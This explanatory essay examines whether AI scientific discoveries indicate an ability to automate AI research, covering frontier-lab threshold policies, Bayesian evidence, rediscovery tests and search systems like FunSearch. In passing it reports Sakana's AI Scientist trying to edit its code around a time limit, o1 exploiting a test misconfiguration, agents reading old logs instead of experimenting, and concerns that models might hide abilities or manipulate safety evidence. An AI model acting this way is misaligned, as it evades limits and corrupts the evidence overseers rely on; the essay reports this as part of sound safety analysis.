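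Even people with access disagreed about the timing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed this "early warning threshold". Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted evidence, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had since crossed it.

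Anthropic now commits to less when a model crosses a threshold than it once did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, write that the old policy matched each level of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace.

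When its models reach the automated-research threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and externally reviewed reports on its progress. If it has clear evidence that it is ahead and that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it promises to delay development at least until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

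On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same post, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. Two weeks is little time to examine a model, but Amodei argued that even a short delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

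### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. The sign of this can be either an agent that is better than human research scientists or a jump between model generations, such as from o1 to o3, that takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024 (four weeks, for example), with that pace lasting several months.

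A company would meet the speed test too late for it to be much of a warning. If the company has to make a generational jump every four weeks for four months, it will have made about four jumps before it meets the test. By then it may have models far stronger than those it designed its safeguards for. OpenAI called this test a lagging indicator. The superhuman research agent is supposed to be the leading indicator, but an agent could speed up research a great deal while still being worse than the best human scientists at some parts of the job. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report applies here too.

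The High level would come earlier, but it is hard to measure because nobody can directly observe what a 2024 researcher with an excellent assistant would have achieved. The comparison gets harder as the work changes.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, links the decision to Astra approaching the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company was still applying the old framework when it classified Astra two weeks later. By November it had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. Because every model must pass these reviews, they depend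 less on spotting exactly when a model crosses a threshold.

Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework "critical capability levels." In the company's 2025 wording, one level for AI research applies when people have used a model to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Another applies when a model could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The acceleration level has the same weakness as OpenAI's speed test, because it applies only after progress has become faster. The automation level could apply earlier, because a company can test what a model can do before putting it to work.

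None of the three companies treats a scientific discovery by itself as crossing a threshold. An AI system could prove a famous theorem or find an unknown enzyme without meeting any of these definitions. OpenAI came closest in the introduction to its 2025 framework, where it said it was on the cusp of systems that could do new science and that these systems would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm, but it didn't make new science a threshold. A company could still use discoveries as evidence that a model has reached a threshold, for example when judging whether an agent is better than human scientists.

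OpenAI has since proposed a different kind of indicator, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the model's average surprisal, so a lower score means better prediction. In a post that built on a November 22 essay by the company's chief scientist, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on shared thresholds and measure them partly by perplexity, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI called perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

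A threshold on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would be a threshold on an indicator, because predicting text well is not harmful in itself. Developers can measure perplexity at any time, without waiting for a striking discovery. They would have to use the same test text for the scores to be comparable. They would also need to know which scores correspond to which dangerous abilities, and two models with similar perplexity may differ a good deal in what they can do after further training.

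Researchers who take the danger seriously aren't sure that any fixed threshold will track it. Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they were split on whether regulators should set red lines, while almost all favored making companies more transparent. Anthropic's repeated rewording of its own threshold gives some support to the doubters, because the company needed several attempts to write down what it was worried about, even though it roughly knew and had full access to its own data.

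### How much a discovery should change our minds

An indicator is useful only if it appears more often when the dangerous ability is present than when it is absent. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the higher the ratio of these two frequencies, the more the indicator raises the probability that the ability is present.

Let A mean that a system can automate AI research, and D that it has made a scientific discovery. Then

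P(A | D) = P(D | A) × P(A) / [P(D | A) × P(A) + P(D | not A) × P(not A)]

where P(A | D) is the probability of A once we have learned D. Suppose that before the discovery we give the system a 0.2 chance of being able to automate AI research, and that a system with this ability has a 0.9 chance of making a discovery. These numbers are only for illustration. We still need the chance that a system without the ability makes a discovery anyway.

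If narrow systems often make discoveries, this chance might be 0.6. The discovery then raises our estimate only slightly, from 0.2 to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or about 0.27. If the chance is 0.05, the estimate rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 0.82.

It may be easier to picture 100 systems, of which 20 can automate AI research:

| | Discoveries common without the ability (0.6) | Discoveries rare without the ability (0.05) |
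|---|---|---|
| Systems with the ability that make a discovery | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Systems without the ability that make a discovery | 48 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Chance that a system with a discovery has the ability | 18 of 66, or 0.27 | 18 of 22, or 0.82 |
| Chance that a system with no discovery has the ability | 2 of 34, or 0.06 | 2 of 78, or 0.03 |

Much of the dispute is about that one number. Both sides could agree that a system able to automate AI research would probably make discoveries in other fields too. The skeptic's examples, such as AlphaFold, are evidence that systems without that ability also make discoveries. People who are alarmed reply that these aren't the kind of discovery they mean.

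Both can be right, because the number depends on how we describe the evidence. "Some program found something new" is weak evidence, since many kinds of program do that. "A general-purpose model chose its own question, and its answer passed an independent check" can be stronger evidence, since far fewer systems could do that, but it won't help much if most of those systems can't do AI research either. We also often know what kind of system made the discovery. Nobody would start with a 0.2 chance that AlphaFold can automate AI research, so its successes shouldn't make anyone worry that it can.

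The starting estimate matters as much as the evidence. Someone who starts at 0.02 instead of 0.2, and agrees that discoveries are rare without the ability, ends up at 0.27 after seeing one. Someone who starts at 0.2 but thinks such discoveries are common even without it also ends up at 0.27. So two people may reach the same estimate for different reasons, or agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about the danger.

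A second discovery is stronger evidence if it comes from a different field or needs a different kind of work. A search program that has found one new arrangement of discs in a square will probably find others, whether or not it can do anything else, so not every further discovery is fresh evidence.

### False alarms and misses

An indicator gives a false alarm when it appears without the ability, and a miss when the ability is present but the indicator is not. In the table, 48 of the 66 alarms are false if discoveries are common among systems without the ability, and 4 of 22 are false if they are rare. In both cases, the indicator misses 2 of the 20 systems that have the ability.

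How many false alarms we should accept depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose missing a system that can automate AI research would be ten times as bad as raising a false alarm. Then it is worth raising the alarm whenever the probability that a system has this ability is above 1 in 11, or about 0.09. Our starting estimate of 0.2 was already above that, so someone who accepts these numbers should take precautions before any discovery happens, and a discovery shouldn't change that decision. The lack of a discovery would change it, because it lowers the probability to 0.06 or less. But this would be reassuring only if people had given the system a fair chance to discover something.

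The calculation also ignores that false alarms make people stop listening. An alarm that went off at every announcement would have gone off in October 2025 over ten Erdős problems whose solutions GPT-5 had only looked up. Requiring an independent check would have prevented that false alarm, but it wouldn't prevent one over a real discovery by a system that is good at nothing else.

Misses can happen because AI research and famous discoveries require somewhat different skills. A model could take over most of the engineering at an AI company, running experiments and fixing code, without producing a result that a mathematician or biologist would notice. The company might also keep its most important findings about AI secret, or a capable system might hide what it can do. Anthropic warns in its policy that once models can automate research, they may be producing much of the evidence about their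 own safety, and that people should then consider whether the models have manipulated it.

In his September 2024 essay *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, Scott Alexander argued that even a good indicator doesn't help if people dismiss it when it appears. Sakana's AI Scientist had tried to change its own code to get around a time limit. OpenAI's o1, codenamed Strawberry, had got through a hacking test by exploiting a mistake in how the testers had set up the computers. Both incidents had ordinary explanations, and Alexander didn't find either very frightening. But people had once imagined that an AI system getting past its limits would be an obvious reason to worry, and when it happened, it looked like a minor software problem. Alexander saw the same pattern in older milestones, which had seemed to require real intelligence until a machine passed them.

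It is sometimes right to explain away a warning sign. People once thought that only a machine with broad intelligence could play excellent chess, and chess programs showed that they were wrong. In terms of Bayes' rule, they learned that P(D | not A) was higher than they had believed. But anyone can raise that estimate after the fact to avoid an unwelcome conclusion, and from outside this looks much like honest learning. The two are easier to tell apart if people write down their estimates beforehand, including which discovery by which kind of system would change their minds. Cole Wyeth did part of this in 2025 by saying that a proof of any open conjecture would count as a novel insight, but did not say what such a proof would imply about a system's ability to do AI research.

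## Does a discovery show ability beyond the training data?

Cole Wyeth's test required only a new result. Premise 1 of the argument for alarm requires more, because a program can produce something new without generalizing.

### Cheap novelty and expensive novelty

A laptop can find a 30-digit prime in a moment by testing random numbers, since about one in 70 numbers of that size is prime. Almost certainly, nobody has ever written that prime down. The result is new and checked, but it doesn't show ability beyond the training data, because the program had none.

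The same method works with words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ different ten-word sequences, and a training set of 100 trillion words contains at most about 10¹⁴ of them. A random sequence is therefore nearly certain to be new, though it is also nearly certain to be nonsense. A filter that removes the nonsense leaves sequences that are new and meaningful. If the filter selects for something mathematicians want, the results can be worth publishing, as FunSearch's were.

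How different a discovery is from the training data matters much more than whether it appears there, and so does the number of wrong answers the system tried first.

Recombination joins known parts in a new way. The link between magnesium and migraine, which Patel brought up in 2025, was a recombination because both halves were already in print. Recombination can take little skill or a lot. A million known facts make about 500 billion pairs, and a system that checks them all needs only enough time. A system that finds a good pair after only a few tries must have some way to tell which facts belong together.

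A system can also succeed on a shifted distribution, meaning cases that its training would rarely or never have produced. A child who has practiced adding three-digit numbers and can then add thirty-digit ones has done this. Much of what language models write is closer to their training data than that. Pietsch, a philosopher of science, points out that they infer general regularities from text and use them to produce meaningful sequences that don't appear in it, but most of these sequences still resemble that text.

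Forming a new concept or theory is harder again. In 1887 the Michelson–Morley experiment failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, the physicist Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink by just enough to hide the effect. Albert Einstein instead gave up the idea that time is the same for everyone. Both used the same formula for time in a moving frame,

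t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the speed of the frame, x is position and c is the speed of light. Earlier physicists had treated t′ as a convenient fiction, while Einstein took it to be what a moving clock really shows. The formula wasn't new, but the theory was, so a search for new text or new equations could have missed one of the great discoveries in physics.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a similar ranking. Budd and Scarfe report in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (2026) that he divides AI creativity into interpolation, extrapolation and invention. Extrapolation and invention give the first premise real support, and recombination gives it some if the system didn't simply try everything.

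### The argument from general relativity

Tom Zahavy, one of Hassabis's researchers, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models can't reach the top of that ranking. He starts from three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If unsupported apples fall and this apple has no support, it will fall. Induction infers the rule from many cases and their results, such as seeing many unsupported apples fall. Abduction is guessing what would explain a surprising result. If an apple drops past the window, perhaps someone upstairs let go of it.

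Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and rapidly getting good at deduction. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he also accepts that they can do an ordinary sort of abduction, in which they pick the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does with symptoms. He denies that they can invent an explanation for which no words exist yet.

His example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1907, the predictions of Newton's theory were almost all correct. Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than the theory predicted, but astronomers attributed this to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Induction therefore had nothing to learn from, and deduction couldn't help because it needs axioms to start from.

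Einstein got his axiom by imagining a physicist in a sealed elevator that accelerates through empty space. Dropped objects would seem to fall together, whatever their weight, as they do on Earth. Experiments had already shown, to about one part in a billion, that an object's resistance to acceleration matches the strength with which gravity pulls it. In Newton's theory this is a coincidence. Einstein concluded that, locally, gravity and acceleration are the same thing. Zahavy calls this step the jump, and thinks it needed a simulated physical experience that reading cannot provide. He suggests that AI systems would need world models, simulations of physical surroundings in which they can act and see what happens.

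Zahavy concedes that a modern language model, given Einstein's assumptions, could plausibly derive general relativity. He also thinks current systems could in principle find mistakes like the one Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann made in 1913. They came very close to the right equations, then dropped them because they wrongly believed that the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. It took two more years to recover from that mistake.

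The history shows that nobody could have found general relativity by fitting curves to planetary data. But a language model learns from text, and the physics literature of 1907 also contained the conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and the newer theory of electromagnetic fields. Zahavy himself says that this conflict drove Einstein and that an AI system might be able to spot it. The elevator story can also be told in a few sentences of text. The evidence that the jump needs physical sensation is mainly Einstein's description of his own thinking, and one person's account can't show that there is no other route.

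Most human discovery is recombination too, and general relativity contains a lot of it. Einstein took the geometry of curved space from Bernhard Riemann, by way of Grossmann, the mathematical description of energy and momentum from Max von Laue, and the suspicion that no state of motion is special from Ernst Mach. This weakens the idea that human scientists do something completely different in kind. But Einstein still had to make a jump, by deciding that a well-known coincidence was a law and rebuilding the rest of physics around it.

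Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences and says that in mathematics the jump would need a different kind of simulation. In his terms, proving a conjecture that someone else has stated is mostly deduction, so the famous proofs of 2026 neither refute nor support his claim. His paper also reports no experiment that could support it.

### Perfect orbits and the wrong law

Zahavy cites an experiment from Harvard and MIT in which a model learned to predict the positions of planets without learning why they move. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. They trained a model with 109 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems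 it had not seen (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect).

The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict orbits too. Newton's advance was a law that explains them and also applies to other problems:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To test whether the model had learned anything like this law, the researchers trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. A model that already used Newton's law should need few examples. For our solar system, they gave it 1 percent of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly.

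They then trained the model on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find one that matched the model's answers. In five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A comparison model that directly received the masses, relative positions and relative velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

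The comparison favored the second model. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass, so the first model may have had no good way to work out the size of the force from positions alone. That could explain errors of scale, but it less easily explains formulas that leave out distance.

The model was also small, was trained only on coordinates, and wasn't asked to look for a law. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a large language model with a laboratory or a computer could find one. It does show that a model can succeed on new cases without having a theory. Vafa and colleagues found the same thing with the board game Othello. Models that nearly always chose legal moves often made mistakes when asked to reconstruct the board. But the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one, so the models had learned as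 much of the game as their task required.

### Trial and feedback

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gives a different reason for denying that such models can make discoveries. In a recorded 2026 speech, *AI Creativity and Discovery*, he argued that discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the ones that work, as evolution and the scientific method both do. According to The Decoder's account, Sutton accepts that generative models produce variations but says evaluation is what they lack most. A model that has only learned to imitate its examples has no way to find out whether a new idea is better than those examples.

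This is a strong argument against pure imitation, but few leading systems now rely on imitation alone. Reinforcement learning can reward a proof for being valid rather than for resembling other proofs. An agent can detect that its idea was wrong by running code or using a proof checker. A language model with such tools can carry out all of Sutton's steps.

But the feedback needs a source, and in Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing*, AI researcher Roberta Raileanu says nobody yet knows how to reward novelty, taste or a promising dead end. General relativity is an extreme example. When Einstein came up with his elevator thought experiment, his idea would not have scored much above Newton's theory on any available measurement. Astronomers did not observe starlight bending around the Sun until years after he had finished the theory.

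Sutton's account also somewhat supports the skeptics about risk. If discovery is only variation, evaluation and retention, a narrow search program can make real discoveries, just as a scientist can.

### Hiding the answer

These arguments are about what a system could do in principle. A more direct approach is to withhold a known discovery from a system and see whether the system makes it again. In March 2025, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested testing a model on a discovery too recent to be in its training data, to see whether it starts asking the right questions. Hassabis has proposed the harder test of giving a model only what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity.

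Disguising the names in a problem shows how much a model depends on recognizing the answer, though it doesn't reliably hide the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested this on a 20-billion-parameter model. The model saw pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's and Lorentz's, and had to say which one reinterpreted the problem instead of patching the old theory. It was right 87 percent of the time with the real names and 48 percent with the names disguised, which is no better than chance. The test used only five episodes, two of them invented, so the figures are rough. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, similarly turns landmark ideas into puzzles without their technical terms, but a strong model may still recognize a famous idea without them.

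Restricting which documents a model can look up also does not help much, because the model may have learned the answer in training. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) treats this as an unsolved problem for its own method.

The cleanest solution is to train a new model on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. They want to know whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 description of a universal computing machine. So far they have reported a more modest test, in which they showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem.

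The models solved a few of the problems. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best one, the model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is real success on a shifted distribution, since Python did not exist in 1930, but it is a very small step. A model of the same design trained on modern web text did far better, as expected, because it had read a great deal of code.

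Keeping later text out of the training data proved difficult. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could state that Franklin Roosevelt had become president and list laws he signed, and the larger one can still give some details of the Second World War and its aftermath. Such leaks can happen when old books have modern introductions, libraries record wrong dates, or software that reads scanned pages inserts modern facts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures them with questions about 2,344 historical events. A correct answer about an event after the cut-off suggests a leak. But a model that is bad at recalling events from before the cut-off may also fail the later questions, even if its training data contains leaks.

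Another approach is to remove knowledge from a trained model. Yang's *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes using further training to make a model forget a result and everything that leads directly to it, then asking the model to derive the result from more basic tools. An independent check, such as a proof assistant, would test whether the derivation was correct.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tried this with 20 classic computer science algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They took three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and made each forget one algorithm at a time. They then gave each model programming problems that needed a method about as fast as the missing one, with 128 attempts per algorithm and feedback after failures.

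Without hints, the models together recovered only 11 of the 20 algorithms, and mostly those with a simple central idea. The two models that reason at length before answering succeeded in 30 and 35 percent of attempts on average, and in about 73 percent when the researchers explained the method step by step. With feedback from another copy of itself, one of these two succeeded more often, but only on the ten algorithms it could already recover. The feedback helped it get ideas to work but didn't lead it to new ones.

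Zhao and colleagues treat these success rates as roughly an upper limit, since some of the knowledge may survive unlearning. The two reasoning models still showed knowledge of Dijkstra's algorithm in more than a quarter of the test questions, so their success there is hard to interpret. But some failures may reflect a general loss of ability caused by unlearning. The largest model's average score on a mathematics contest fell from 82 to 68 percent, and to 46 percent after unlearning one of the algorithms that no model recovered.

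The researchers also ran a simpler test on four models, two of them larger, that had not been made to forget anything. They prevented the models from writing the algorithms' names. Success rates fell by an average of 23 percentage points, which suggests that the models often use the name to recall the method. The models could still solve most of the problems at least some of the time.

In a still smaller experiment, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026, *Nothing from Something*) trained models on sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, leaving out every sum in which zero was one of the numbers or the answer. The models saw the digit 0 only at the end of answers such as 10. They then had to solve problems like 3 − 3, and none learned to, including two with a billion parameters. When the researchers left out a digit from the middle of the range instead, a model did much better, perhaps because it could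 work out the missing digit from those on either side.

A few examples partly corrected this failure. When 64 of the 10,000 training problems included zero, a model first trained on ordinary English without mathematical symbols solved more than 60 percent of the test problems. It needed about half as many examples as a model with no earlier training on text. Language evidently helped the model learn the new concept but didn't supply the concept itself. These models are tiny by current standards and did no step-by-step reasoning. People also took many centuries to turn zero from a mark for an empty place into a number.

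Researchers can avoid relying on past discoveries by testing AI agents in invented worlds. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, gives agents simulated worlds with hidden rules to work out by experiment. No training set contains these rules. But when early versions left old logs within reach, some agents looked for previous attempts instead of experimenting, so the test environment must also be secure.

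### How strong the evidence would be

If a model trained only on old text discovered relativity, that would tell us a lot, provided that no later text had leaked into its training data. Failure would tell us little about the best current models, because models trained only on old text are weak. There is so little of it, and much of it is badly scanned.

Suppose we start with a 0.2 chance that a model can form new theories, and that a model with this ability has a 0.3 chance of passing a hard rediscovery test. If leaks and luck let a model without the ability pass 3 percent of the time, a pass raises our estimate to 0.71. If they let it pass 15 percent of the time, a pass raises the estimate only to 0.33. A failure lowers the estimate from 0.2 to 0.15 in the first case and 0.17 in the second. These numbers are invented, but they show why researchers working on such tests work so hard to rule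 out leaks.

Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, want to make rediscovering a great breakthrough a standard for AI. A team of experts would act as the system's research assistants, supplying only experimental results that scientists of the period could have obtained. An earlier version of *The Einstein Test* (2025) calls passing it a strong signal of superintelligence. That overstates what a single pass would show, because the examiners choose a problem they know can be solved, while the original scientists didn't know whether it could be. Even the examiners' choice of starting material can be a hint. A series of passes in different fields, with the failures published too, would be much better evidence.

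An unsolved problem has one great advantage over all these tests, because there is no existing answer to leak. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a note that Sloan (2026) admires in *The human voice*. The proof is strong evidence against mere recall, but weaker evidence of a new concept, because its parts may all have been in print.

The orbit experiment suggests a way to tell these apart. Someone with a new theory can apply it to problems other than the one that prompted it, as Newton did when he explained the tides as well as the planets. After a system makes a discovery, researchers could give it related problems that it hasn't seen and that the new idea should make easy. If it solves them quickly, it has probably learned something general. If it has to start another enormous search each time, the first discovery is much weaker evidence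 of what else it can do.

The first premise of the argument about AI research may not require a system to produce a completely new theory. Useful improvements to AI systems can come from recombining known methods and getting them to work under new conditions. Even if Zahavy is right that language models can't make Einstein's jump, they could still find many such improvements. A discovery supports the premise to the extent that the system reached it in few attempts, far from its examples, and can do something similar on a different problem.

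## How narrow search systems make discoveries

The search systems that skeptics cite need many attempts. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023, tried about a million programs to get its results. A discovery made this way can require much less ability than people assume.

### The search loop

As with the discs in a square, people write the evaluator, and the computer repeatedly varies the candidates that score best. Systems such as FunSearch start from a simple solution, which people usually supply and which can be very bad. Each new version that passes the evaluator's checks goes into a database with its score. The program then picks candidates from the database, favoring high scores, and the generator proposes a changed version.

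A search that always builds on its best candidate so far can get stuck, because every small change may make that candidate worse even though a very different one would beat it. FunSearch therefore runs several separate populations of programs, called islands. It periodically empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from one of the surviving islands.

### A worked case

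FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of grid points that contain no line. The mathematician Terence Tao once called the problem of finding the largest ones "perhaps my favourite open question".

On a 3-by-3 grid, each point has two coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. Coordinates are added modulo 3, so 3 counts as 0. Three different points form a line if their sum is (0,0). For example, (0,0), (0,1) and (0,2) form a line because they add up to (0,3), which is (0,0). Some lines wrap around the edge of the grid and don't look straight when drawn.

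Suppose the current candidate is the set (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1). The evaluator has to check four triples:

(0,0) + (0,1) + (1,0) = (1,1)

(0,0) + (0,1) + (1,1) = (1,2)

(0,0) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,1)

(0,1) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,2)

None of the sums is (0,0), so the set contains no line and scores 4. If the generator then proposes adding (2,2), the evaluator computes (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3) = (0,0). These three points form a line, so the evaluator rejects the new set. Adding any of the other four unused points would also complete a line. No cap set on this grid has more than four points, which a computer can confirm by checking all 2⁹ = 512 possible sets.

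In eight dimensions there are 3⁸ = 6,561 points, far too many to check every possible set of them. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues) puts the number of possibilities at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰, which has more than 760 digits. But a single set is still easy to check. For any two points, exactly one other point would complete the line, so testing a set of 512 points takes only 130,816 lookups, one for each pair.

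FunSearch doesn't propose the sets directly. Its language model writes a short function that gives every point a priority. A fixed program, written by the researchers, goes through the points from highest priority to lowest and adds each one unless it would complete a line. If the program takes the points in dictionary order, it ends up with every point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. That makes 2ⁿ points in n dimensions, which is the best possible for n = 2 but falls behind as n grows:

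| Dimensions | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary order | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Best known before FunSearch | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 496 |
| FunSearch | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 512 |

Mathematicians know the maximum size of a cap set, a set of points with no three in a line, only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions, FunSearch raised the record from 496 points to 512. The entire discovery is a better order in which to consider points when building the set.

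### Discoveries without language models

Computers were making mathematical discoveries by search long before this. In the 1930s, Herbert Robbins conjectured that three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them state that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. The third is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

where one can read + as "or" and n as "not". Robbins couldn't prove the conjecture, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students also worked on it.

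McCune's *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (1996) describes how his program EQP settled the question. Another researcher, Winker, had already shown that it would be enough to find two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). EQP started from the assumption that no such pair existed, then derived equations from this assumption and the three axioms until it reached a contradiction. It found the proof on October 10, 1996, after about eight days of computing with 30 megabytes of memory. A separate, very simple program then checked a version of the proof.

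In December the news made the front page of the *New York Times*, which wrote that the proof "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it". Beeson's *The Mechanization of Mathematics* reports that the proof was only fifteen lines long, and that nobody noticed the program had finished until a day later. Beeson also points out that the problem can be solved without knowing what the symbols mean, since only the equations matter.

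EQP could only work with equations, and it had more help than the headlines suggested. *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (Marciszewski, 1997) quotes McCune as saying that the user ran the program many times and adjusted its settings after seeing the output. Those adjustments took judgment, even though the user didn't know the solution.

AlphaFold, the skeptics' most famous example, predicts instead of searching. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. DeepMind trained a neural network on the shapes of many proteins, which laboratories had worked out by experiment. Given a new chain, the network predicts its shape without needing an outside evaluator to score thousands of alternatives first. An experiment can check the prediction later. Undark notes that AlphaFold could produce detailed structures faster than laboratories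 could.

In one way, AlphaFold supports the skeptics better than a search program does. It succeeds on proteins that weren't in its training data, so luck over many tries can't explain its results. But it generalizes only to other proteins. It can't choose a disease to study, design an experiment, or help prove the Robbins conjecture.

DeepMind's AlphaTensor, from October 2022, searched for ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, using as few multiplications of single numbers as possible. The usual method takes eight multiplications for two 2-by-2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. It also works when each entry is itself a block of numbers, so applying it first to the blocks and then within them multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices using 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

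*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for faster methods into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional block of numbers that represents the matrix multiplication, and each move corresponds to one multiplication step. The player tries to reduce the board to zeros in as few moves as possible. Any game that reaches all zeros gives a correct method, so the evaluator only has to count the moves.

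Google DeepMind says AlphaTensor started with no knowledge of existing matrix multiplication methods and rediscovered Strassen's before finding better ones. For 4-by-4 matrices, it found a method that needs only 47 multiplications, but that method works only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaTensor's developers designed its neural network around the structure of this one problem and would have had to rebuild much of it to look for cap sets.

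### Language models as generators

FunSearch replaced the specialized generator with Codey, a code-writing language model trained on a large collection of existing programs. Each prompt contained two earlier priority functions, the worse one first, and Codey wrote a third. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the model made little use of information about the problem, and describe it as a source of varied, valid programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". Their results didn't depend much on which language model they used, as long as it was trained on enough code.

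FunSearch's answers are short programs, so people can read them. The researchers noticed that one program treated certain groups of coordinates alike, and restricted the next search to solutions with that symmetry. This helped them with the harder question of how fast the largest cap set grows as dimensions are added. Its size in n dimensions grows roughly like Cⁿ, and mathematicians had proved that C lies between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch raised the lower limit to 2.2202. This improvement, which depended on the symmetry the researchers had noticed, was the largest in 20 years, though it closed less than half a percent of the gap.

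Besides its work on cap sets, FunSearch found good rules for packing items into bins, but people had to write a new evaluator and a new outline program for each problem. It couldn't prove theorems, because a proof checker that only accepts or rejects doesn't measure whether one failed proof is closer to correct than another.

AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, applies the same loop to larger programs. The comparison below comes from Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*:

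| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it rewrites | One function of up to 20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to test one candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Candidates needed | A million or more | Thousands |
| Effect of a larger language model | None | Better results |

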